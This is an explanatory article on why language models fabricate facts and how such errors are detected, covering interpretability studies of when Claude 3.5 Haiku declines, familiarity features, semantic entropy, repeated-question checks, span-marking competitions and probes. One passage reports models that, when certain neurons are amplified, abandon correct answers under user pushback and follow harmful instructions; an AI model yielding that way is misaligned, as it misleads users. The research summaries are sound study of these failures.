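Statistical theory predicts how often a model should be wrong, but it doesn't explain why the model answers one question and declines another. Researchers at Anthropic looked for the reason inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. They asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on the team, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

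In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) wanted to know why the model answered at all. They do not find its choice of title very surprising, because once the model has begun to answer, a famous deep learning paper is a reasonable guess for a deep learning researcher.

### Tracing one answer

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each producing a number. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The Anthropic team therefore trained a second network to imitate the first, using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme. The researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

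For a single prompt, they then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features strengthened or weakened which others as the model produced the next token. They remove the minor connections and group similar features by hand. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph runs from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin.

The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers increase or decrease the activity of a group of features in Claude itself while it runs. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

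### The two Michaels

The team compared questions about which sport Michael Jordan, the basketball player, plays with similar questions about Michael Batkin, apparently an invented person. When Claude had to continue a sentence about Batkin's sport outside a chat, it wrote "pickleball". In a chat, it apologised and said it had no definite record of him.

In the graph for the chat question, one group of features pushed towards naming a sport, and a stronger group, labelled "can't answer", pushed towards an apology. In other texts, the "can't answer" features are active when an assistant lacks information or corrects a false premise. Here they received input from features that respond to the chat format and from "unknown name" features, which seem to become active whenever a name appears. Declining therefore seems to be Claude's default in a chat.

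Jordan's name activated other features, which the researchers labelled "known answer" and "known entity". These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude answered "Basketball". The table shows what happened when the researchers changed these features, including for the two questions about papers.

| Question about | Normal reply | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Activate the "known" features | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
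| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppress the "known answer" features | Sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Activate the "unknown name" features | Does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Activate the "known answer" features | Fabricates an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | The ImageNet paper | Strongly suppress the "known" features | Eventually declines |

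For Karpathy, several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model recognised the name, and that this was enough to suppress the refusal even though the model lacked the answer. The features respond to the person named in the question, not to the particular fact it asks for. For someone as famous as Jordan, a model that recognises the name can usually also supply the fact, because training data with a lot about a person usually includes which sport they play.

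The interventions on Batkin and Batson support this explanation well, but the third row of the table does not fit it. The researchers also had to push the features much harder than normal use ever does, and they conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to publish. Even in those cases, the graph leaves out most of the computation. It does not explain how the model selects which earlier words to use, and it has gaps where the imitation differs from Claude. The explanation of the false credit also rests on one question about one author, in a two-year-old model.

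### Familiar names in other models

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature responded to known subjects of all four types and another to unknown ones. The second was active for the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and for a nonexistent film called *20 Angry Men*.

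The researchers found these features in the base models, but changing them also affected the chat versions. They asked the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown subjects. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they removed its influence from the weights, the model declined much less often than usual. This suggests that pretraining teaches a model to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that post-training then teaches it to use this difference to decide when to decline. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

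The two teams disagree about which features matter most. In Claude, the "unknown name" features could not make the model decline the question about Jordan. In Gemma 2, a smaller model, the "unknown" feature alone made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening its "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The models may differ, or the teams may have adjusted the features by different amounts.

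Ferrando and colleagues also found that the "unknown" feature weakens recall. When this feature was strong, the parts of the network that retrieve facts about a name gave that name less weight. Gemma 2's statements about its own knowledge were less reliable. When asked whether it was sure it knew a subject, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown subjects.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested newer models on Polish names, so this is the most relevant experiment for Finnish. Gemma 4 12B normally declined 24 per cent of questions about well-known Polish athletes, 81 per cent about obscure ones and 64 per cent about invented ones. Brzezinka worked out how the model's internal activity differed between known and unfamiliar athletes, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered. Shifting the activity towards "unfamiliar" made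 the model decline every question about the well-known athletes. Shifting it towards "known" made the model answer every question, and it wrote fluent biographies of the invented athletes. Random changes of the same size produced garbled text but never a refusal. Each group had only 42 athletes, and Brzezinka used the same athletes to find the difference and to test it, so the effect may be somewhat smaller for other names.

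The largest models from three other families in the experiment, Bielik and PLLuM (both adapted to Polish) and Qwen3, each gave 1,600 answers without declining once. Their internal activity still distinguished real names from invented ones, generally better than their written answers did. A model can therefore have a usable internal signal of whether a name is familiar without having learned to decline when it isn't. Gemma 4's refusals also depended on more than a lack of knowledge. In a larger set of real names, it declined 52 to 64 per cent of the time for people, depending on their profession, but only 3 per cent of the time for cities.

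### Not knowing and erring despite knowing

Familiarity is only one reason a model answers wrongly. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separate questions a model can't answer from questions it gets wrong even though it can answer them. They asked Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each trivia question six times. They counted a model as knowing a fact if all six answers were right and as not knowing it if none were, and they excluded questions with mixed results.

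The researchers then changed the text around the questions each model knew the answer to. In the mildest version, they told the model to be factual and precise and gave one worked example. The models now got 4 to 12 per cent of these questions wrong. Llama, for instance, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but now answered "Arctic fox". When they put three wrong answers to other questions before the real question, the error rate rose to between 11 and 24 per cent.

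A further instruction to be factual even if the text was flawed corrected 9 to 51 per cent of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, but at most 3.2 per cent of the others. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers had selected the first set of errors from cases where the models answered correctly under another wording, so almost any change would probably correct some of them. *HACK*, a later paper from the same research group, therefore altered the models' internal activity instead. This removed up to 22 per cent of the errors made despite knowledge and less than 8 per cent of the others.

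Models sometimes make errors of this kind with high certainty. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured how certain models were when they gave a wrong answer to a question they could answer. By the researchers' thresholds, the models were certain in 10 to 40 per cent of these cases. About a fifth of the wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5 in Mistral 7B's base version, and at least 0.9 after post-training.

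It is not clear which kind of error Claude made about Karpathy. Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a case of not knowing, but they do not report asking the question in other ways. Karpathy has written widely cited papers on describing images in words, and he co-wrote "ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge", whose title begins with the same word as the paper Claude named. Claude may well have been able to name one of these if the question had been worded differently. If so, rephrasing it might have been enough to get a correct answer, whereas a model that lacks the fact has to search for it or decline.

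### Errors that resemble recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's internal activity mainly reveals whether the model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. Their example is Barack Obama, whom training texts often mention together with Chicago. That association can help a model answer where Obama studied, but can also lead it to say that he was born in Chicago.

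To separate the two kinds of error, they gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 sentences to complete and blocked the flow of information from the person or thing named in each one. If this changed the prediction a lot, the wrong answer had depended on the name. About 16 per cent of the wrong answers were of this kind, and they were much more common for famous subjects:

| How well known the subject is | Right | Wrong, based on associations with the name | Wrong, largely independent of the name |
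|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Inside the network, the errors based on associations looked much like correct recall. The similarity comes partly from how the researchers defined these errors, but interventions not used in the definition also showed it. Detectors that read internal states were also far worse at detecting these errors.

The difference matters for training a model to decline. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama on examples of errors that did not depend on the name, it declined 82 per cent of new cases like them, but also 29.5 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on errors based on associations, it declined only 33 per cent of new ones. If this holds for chatbots, more training in saying "I don't know" will help most with obscure people and least with famous ones.

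Karpathy's case seems to belong with the famous ones, since his name and the ImageNet paper often occur in the same texts. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes a related error. A prompt described Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur and photo artist, but the model settled on the more famous Elon Musk, whom training texts connect much more often with founding technology companies. In Karpathy's case, the model substituted a more famous paper for the right one.

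Other wrong answers may arise differently. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compared activity during true and false answers to factual questions. During false answers, a group of features labelled as recalling entities was less active, and a group that retrieves real names and roles was more active. This would fit a model that supplies a name of the right type without the fact that belongs to it. Common misconceptions showed a different pattern, and the paper concludes that hallucination has no single mechanism.

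### Neurons linked to fabrication

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for fabrication in individual neurons. They recorded six models' activity during right and wrong answers to trivia questions, then used a program to select the few neurons that best predicted a wrong answer, between 1 and 35 in every 100,000. In Gemma 3 27B, activity in these neurons predicted whether an answer was right or wrong with 83.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.2 per cent for the same number of random neurons. The selected neurons also worked for questions about invented things in most of the models, but in Llama 3.1 8B they were less accurate than random ones.

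When the researchers amplified these neurons, the models generally became more compliant. They accepted more false premises, gave up correct answers more readily when a user objected, and followed more harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons carry a general tendency to give users what they ask for, and that fabrication is one result. This fits the findings about Claude, which also concern whether a model answers at all. Neither set of findings explains where the false detail comes from. The neurons also predicted errors in the base models, which supports Kalai and colleagues' view that the problem begins in pretraining.

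A retest has since made the claim look weaker. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the selection in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model. The selected neurons again predicted errors, but switching them off had little effect. On trivia questions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent, so only about one point of the fall was specific to the selected neurons. In the medical model, accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

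Cavus and colleagues take these small changes as confirmation that the neurons influence the answers. But accuracy fell, whereas we would expect it to rise if the neurons were a cause of false answers. The drop may include refusals to answer questions the models would otherwise have got right, since the scoring counts refusals as wrong, but the figures do not separate refusals from errors.

The retest also found that 19 of 22 selected neurons behaved much like others the program had not selected, and that slightly different training examples led it to select different neurons. The neurons are a useful warning sign, but there is little reason to think fabrication is located in them.

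### A well-known politician and an obscure event

None of these experiments involved Finnish politics, so what follows is inference. Suppose a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku why the government talks that Petteri Orpo led before 2023 failed, when there were no such talks. Because many texts mention Orpo, his name should activate the "known" features, which should suppress the "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" features are also active when an assistant corrects a false premise, so suppressing them would make the model less likely to decline to answer or to correct the user. It would then produce a plausible account of the talks. If the question named a little-known member of parliament instead, the model should decline more often.

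It might not be that simple. Orpo is much less famous internationally than Michael Jordan, and Gemma 4 declined about a quarter of the questions about well-known Polish athletes. Asking in English instead of Finnish might not make much difference, because Brzezinka found that the familiarity signal in six models stayed nearly the same when the question switched from Polish to English but kept the same name. A model that never declines would presumably invent an answer for either politician. GPT-4o rejected most of the false premises about German politicians at rival parties' conferences, although it had probably read about many of those politicians, so a familiar name does not always prevent a correction.

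A researcher could test the prediction by asking the same question about failed talks while changing the name, using party leaders, obscure members of parliament and invented people. The test would need a model that sometimes declines to answer. If the model fabricated talks as often for the invented people as for the party leaders, familiarity with the name could not be the main cause.

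## Asking the same question many times

Reading a model's internal activity requires access to its weights, which the makers of most leading chatbots don't release, but anyone can ask a chatbot the same question again. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates. Even someone who doesn't know the correct date can tell that at least two of them were wrong.

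The best-known way to measure such disagreement is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and three colleagues at the University of Oxford described in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024).

### From ten answers to one number

The method has four steps:

1. The program puts the question to the model ten times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
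2. It sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other being true. A second language model judges this. The program compares each new answer with the first one in every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
3. It estimates the probability of each group by adding up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in it, then rescaling so that the groups total 1. If the developer does not reveal those probabilities, the program uses each group's share of the answers, which works about as well.
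4. It computes the entropy of the groups, where p is the probability of each one:

SE = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a user asks who co-wrote a certain novelist's first book, and ten answers give four surnames.

| Name given | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laine | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| Salo | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Heikkinen | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Koski | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.280 |

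The entropy is about 1.28 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 3.6 equally likely names. If all ten answers named Laine, p would be 1 and the entropy would be 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. Ten different names would give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. The score doesn't show which name is right, and all four names are wrong if the novelist wrote the book alone.

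Researchers had used entropy to measure uncertainty long before the Oxford method, which added the step of grouping answers by meaning. Without grouping, a program treats "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three different answers. In the example above, a model that named Laine ten times in ten different wordings would score 2.30 if the program compared only the words, and would look less certain than the model that named four different people.

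The program can also group answers wrongly. When the researchers asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the year 1998 and others the full date, 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the two kinds of answer in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable fabrication.

### The 2024 results

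Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. They used 400 questions from each of five collections, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, real Google searches and school arithmetic. They left out the source passages that came with some questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given those passages.

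Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Showing the model its own answers and asking if the best one is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| A program trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

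Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. It still misordered about one pair in five, partly because the test counted every wrong answer, including those a model repeats each time.

Long answers need an extra step because two biographies of the same person may differ only in what they cover. The researchers had GPT-4 write about 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else about them online, and extracted 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the program averaged the entropy over the questions. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

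Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had already tried a simpler approach to long answers. They had GPT-3 write 238 biographies, checked the 1,908 sentences by hand and found errors in 73 per cent. GPT-3 then wrote each biography 20 more times, and ChatGPT judged whether each new version supported each original sentence. A sentence that few versions supported was probably false. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, about 93 per cent of the sentences this method flagged contained errors, compared with 88 per cent for the best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities and 73 per cent for flagging at random.

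### Who wrote this title?

Repeated questions can also expose an invented book or article. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) borrowed a technique from detectives, who question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what they saw. A witness inventing a story can easily answer "yes" every time, but will find it harder to give the same details as another witness.

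The team, which included Kalai, picked 200 topics in computer science and asked six models for five titles on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They searched Bing for every title in quotation marks and counted it as invented if nothing came up. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each reached the same result as the Bing search on at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8 per cent of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6 per cent and the largest Llama 2 model 66.2 per cent.

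The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. In the direct method, they asked ten times whether the title existed, using three different wordings, and counted the yeses. In the indirect method, they asked in three separate sessions who the authors were, then had the model estimate how much the lists overlapped.

For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the indirect question worked better than any of the direct ones. For GPT-4, the indirect question (AUROC 0.878) and the best direct one (0.887) worked about equally well. Combining both kinds of question gave the best result for every model, though neither kind worked well for the smaller Llama 2 models.

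The paper prints the overlap scores for 60 of GPT-4's titles, picked at random from those that Bing did and did not find:

| Overlap between the lists of authors | Invented titles | Real titles |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 26 | 5 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 (identical) | 1 | 19 |

Keeping only the titles with a perfect score would have left 19 real titles and one invented one, whose wording was very close to a real book's. It would also have discarded 11 real titles. GPT-4 could apparently reproduce a real title without being able to name its authors, so inconsistent answers about the authors are much weaker evidence that a title is invented than consistent answers are that it is real.

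Consistent answers can also mislead. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and credited it in all three sessions to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Invented titles often resemble real ones, so a model may repeatedly name whoever wrote the most similar real work.

The models in that experiment are old, but Naser found a similar pattern in ten newer ones. Naser sent each request for references to the same model three times. Of the references that appeared in only one run, 28.6 per cent matched a real work, compared with 88.9 per cent of those that appeared in two or three. Agreement between different models was an even stronger sign that a work was real. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5 per cent matched a real work, compared with 87.4 per cent of those that two gave and 95.6 per cent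 of those that three or more gave.

These filters favour famous works, since the models mostly gave real references that other researchers had cited hundreds of times. A real but obscure Finnish article would probably appear in only one list and look invented. Models from the same company also shared more titles with each other than with other companies' models, so their agreement is presumably weaker evidence that a title is real.

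### The same wrong answer every time

Asking the same question many times does not expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Farquhar acknowledged this in a University of Oxford announcement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues measured the problem in four models, using trivia and science questions. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones, which is about chance or worse. The second result follows largely from the definition, because an answer that never varies has an entropy close to zero, while some right answers vary a little and so look more suspicious.

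In nine models with between 1 and 72 billion weights, Tan and colleagues found that larger models gave far fewer wrong answers that changed between attempts, but about as many consistent wrong answers, or slightly more. If this continues, asking the same question repeatedly will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

The most recent large test supports this concern. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or adding irrelevant details, with three versions of each change. They counted an answer as consistent if it scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 means that every version got the same answer.

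| Questions | Wrong answers | Share that were consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysts' exam, level 1 | 515 | 48% |
| Financial analysts' exam, level 2 | 542 | 58% |
| Market technicians' exam | 630 | 60% |
| Calculations from financial tables | 327 | 83% |
| All | 2,014 | 60% |

In 78 per cent of the consistent errors, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every version of the question. Keeping only the consistent answers would still have cut the error rate from 8.7 to 5.8 per cent. But a reader who took consistency as proof would have accepted most of the mistakes.

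These figures may not apply to obscure facts. Three of the four sets were multiple-choice, so a model had only a few possible wrong answers, whereas a model that has to guess a co-author's name has thousands of possibilities. The fourth set gave the model the data it needed, so an error there usually means a faulty calculation.

The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA is more relevant here because SimpleQA's questions are open-ended. A wrong answer survived the check only if the model gave it twice. About a third of the wrong answers survived for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. Even without the check, Claude declined about a third of the questions, far more than the other models did. It may already have avoided many of the guesses that a second answer would have exposed. If so, asking twice will help less as developers train models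 to decline when they are unsure.

Some of the errors a model repeats consistently are misconceptions that many people share. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA and got an AUROC of only 0.58. Post-training may also make errors consistent. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that models trained to follow instructions may vary their answers very little even when they are uncertain, which makes the entropy misleadingly low.

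In a long answer, one fabrication can also make the next look more reliable. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this in four small Qwen3 models. False claims that directly followed another false claim had 28 to 34 per cent lower semantic entropy than the first in a series, and were nearly four times as common. Chakrabarti explains that the model treats its first false claim as settled and builds on it. For instance, once the constructed answer about Petteri Orpo's government talks has placed their collapse in June 2019, later sentences only have to fit that date.

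Asking a different model can catch some consistent errors, but it is unclear how many. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake in only 9.6 per cent of the cases where Qwen 2.5 14B was consistently wrong. In the finance test, however, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong in 159 cases, compared with the roughly 45 that Zhang and colleagues calculated would occur if the models' errors were independent. The exam questions may have been hard in a way that misled both models.

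Changing the question may also help. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28 per cent of a set of difficult science questions for every person who ran them. But when the researchers shuffled the answer options on 48 of the questions, the model's most frequent answer stayed the same on only 56 per cent of them, so some of its apparent certainty depended on where an answer appeared in the list.

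### What the repetition costs

For short questions, Farquhar and colleagues had the model give ten answers instead of the usual one. The program must then make 18 comparisons if all ten answers mean the same thing (nine pairs, each compared in both directions), or 90 if they all differ. SelfCheckGPT can take even more computation. The biographies had eight sentences on average, so checking one meant generating 20 more biographies and making about 160 comparisons.

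In a University of Oxford article, Yarin Gal, senior author on the *Nature* paper, called this "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. That is reasonable for a medical question, but less so for a service that answers millions of casual ones.

Much of the benefit comes from the first few repetitions. SelfCheckGPT's scores for whole texts had a correlation of 0.76 with the human ratings when it used four extra biographies, and 0.78 when it used 20. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy with much less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) also reduces computation, by predicting semantic entropy from the model's internal activity during a single answer.

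*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) also describes a method that needs only one answer. The method calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities at each token, then combines the average with the highest value. Across eight sets of questions and ten models, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that need several answers. But it requires the token probabilities, which ordinary chatbot users do not see.

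Measures of uncertainty that take less computation than asking repeatedly cannot solve the problem of confident errors. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can be confident about something it has made up, and that a confident "I don't know" scores the same as a confident right answer. When the paper's tests measured the model's confidence as it generated answers about citations, confidence tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The paper recommends looking citations up instead.

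### Repeating a question by hand

A reader can do a rough version of this without any software by asking a chatbot the same question three to five times and comparing the names, dates and titles in the answers. Each attempt should be in a new conversation, with any memory feature turned off. Otherwise the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues from, and it will tend to repeat them.

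The table shows the chance that all the answers would agree, so that a reader would notice nothing wrong, in two hypothetical cases. In the first, the model gives one of four false names, in the same proportions as in the earlier example. In the second, it gives the same false name nine times in ten and a different false name each of the other times.

| Times asked | Four names (40, 30, 20 and 10%) | One name 90% of the time |
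|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 81% |
| 3 | 10% | 73% |
| 5 | 1% | 59% |

Three attempts will usually expose a model that is guessing freely, but even five will often miss one that favours a particular mistake.

The wording of the question also matters. "Who wrote this book?" is a better test than "Did Laine write this book?", because a model can agree with a suggestion every time without having any information. A false premise causes the same problem. If a reader repeatedly asks why the government talks that Orpo led before 2023 failed, the reasons may vary, which would be a useful warning. But the model may still treat the talks as real in every answer, because the question implies that they took place. Asking who led the talks after the 2019 election would be better.

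If the answers differ, the reader should treat the fact as unknown and look it up, even if one answer was more common. If they agree, it is worth asking a chatbot from another company, or asking about a related detail such as the book's publisher. For anything important, the reader should still check a library catalogue or newspaper archive, since GPT-4 was perfectly consistent about the book that Hillier and Lieberman never wrote.

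## Marking the false words in an answer

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a reader needs to know which words to doubt. SelfCheckGPT, the method that compares a biography with 20 rewritten versions, gives each sentence a single score, but a sentence may contain a correct name and an invented year. In 2025 the organisers of the Mu-SHROOM competition asked research teams to mark the exact characters that were false.

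### The Mu-SHROOM competition

Mu-SHROOM was task 3 of SemEval-2025, a workshop where teams test language software on shared problems. Forty-three teams made 2,618 submissions. Finnish was one of the 14 languages, along with Arabic, Basque, Catalan, Chinese, Czech, English, Farsi, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Spanish and Swedish.

The organisers collected answers to factual questions from models whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. According to *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025), the test set had 1,902 answers, with about 100 each in Basque, Catalan, Czech and Farsi and about 150 in each of the other languages, including Finnish.

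Several people marked the false parts of each answer. In one English example, the small model Falcon 7B was asked when Chance the Rapper debuted and answered, "Chance the Rapper debuted in 2011."

| Part of the answer | Share of annotators who marked it | Counted as false |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the Rapper | 0 | No |
| debuted in | 0.0909 | No |
| 2011 | 0.5455 | Yes |

These shares equal 1/11 and 6/11, so there were presumably 11 annotators, five of whom left the year unmarked. The rapper's first mixtape came out in 2012, but someone who counts earlier performances as a debut might accept 2011.

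People can also agree that an answer is wrong and still mark different words. In a Chinese example, a model was asked to list films by the Russian director Andrei Konchalovsky. It named *Russian Ark* and *Moscow Does Not Believe in Tears*, which are real films, but by Alexander Sokurov and Vladimir Menshov. An annotator could mark the title, the year after it or the whole entry. The organisers reported high disagreement among annotators, which these examples may explain.

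### Scoring the marks

The first of the competition's two measures is overlap, which is the number of characters that both the people and the system marked divided by the number that either marked. If people mark 20 characters, the system marks 30 and they share 15, then 20 + 30 − 15 = 35 characters are marked in total, and the overlap is 15/35, or about 0.43.

In the rapper's case, people had marked only the four digits of "2011". A system that marked "in 2011" would therefore score 4/7, or 0.57, and one that marked the whole answer would score 4/34, or 0.12.

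Overlap is a strict measure for some kinds of error. The constructed answer about Petteri Orpo begins "The talks broke down in June 2019." One annotator might mark only the date, and another the whole sentence, because there were no such talks. Both know the sentence is false, but their marks overlap on only 9 of 34 characters, or 0.26.

The measure also makes it hard to compare results across languages. A system that marks every character gets a score equal to the share of the text that is false, so it does better in a language where the models make more mistakes. The organisers found that the amount of fabrication varied between languages, so the same overlap in Finnish and English could be a good result in one and poor in the other.

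For the second measure, each system gives every character a probability of being false. The organisers then correlate these probabilities with the share of annotators who marked each character. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the rapper's case, a system that gave "2011" a probability of 0.5, "debuted in" 0.1 and the rest 0 would score close to 1. Unlike the first measure, this one gives a system credit for being unsure where annotators disagreed.

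### Panels of models

One of the best systems for Finnish imitated the way people had marked the answers. In *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025) had one language model pick out suspicious passages and three others vote on each. A language model does not always copy a passage exactly, so another program looked for the closest match in the original answer. The system came second in Finnish, Swedish and German and first in Arabic and Basque.

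A team from Central China Normal University also used several models, giving each a different role and having them mark the answer in parallel. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) reports that the models used outside information as well as their own knowledge, and that a small experiment showed that supplying outside information was important. This is to be expected, since it is hard to recognise a wrong year without knowing the right one.

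Both systems have to run several more models on every answer, which takes time and money. It is also unclear how well they would work on answers from today's chatbots. Falcon 7B dates from 2023, and some of the errors in the collection are crude. In the answer about Konchalovsky, for example, a film title is followed by "18% White" instead of a year. A newer model would more likely give a plausible year.

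### A probe on every token

A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can mark false words with less computation because the model produces that activity anyway. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to mark invented names, dates, references and similar details while a model was still writing.

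At each token, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts only w and b. The researchers read h from a layer about 95 per cent of the way through the network.

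To train the probes, the researchers needed many answers with the false details marked. They began with LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for factual information, and wrote about ten times as many new ones, including requests for biographies, references and accounts of court cases. They asked the models for as many specific details as possible, which encourages fabrication. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates and other details in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each detail as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted details with either of the last two labels as fabrications.

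The labels are useful but far from perfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with Claude on 84 per cent. In another check, the researchers put 904 errors into passages based on Wikipedia. Claude found 729 of them, or 80.6 per cent, but also flagged 15.8 per cent of the unchanged details.

A false detail may have only one false token. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be in the last two digits. If the probe were trained to give every token in that phrase a high score, it would learn to mark the word "born" as likely false. The researchers therefore gradually shifted the focus of training to the highest score within each detail, so that a false detail needs at least one high-scoring token and a true detail should have none.

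They also tried a stronger version that adds a small set of trainable weights, called LoRA adapters, to the layers below the probe. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two models they studied most closely.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
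| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The medical and mathematical results are the most impressive, because the probes' training data contained neither kind of question, though it did include questions similar to the trivia. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the plain entropy of the token probabilities did slightly better than the simple probe on trivia (0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy did marginally better than the probe on mathematics.

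The adapters change the model, so they may also change what it writes. When the researchers penalised such changes during training, Llama 3.1 8B's output stayed very close to the original and the AUROC on long answers was still 0.89. With little or no penalty, some models expressed uncertainty more often, although nobody had trained them to do so.

Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, and adding more trivia questions did not narrow the gap. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on trivia than probes trained on trivia.

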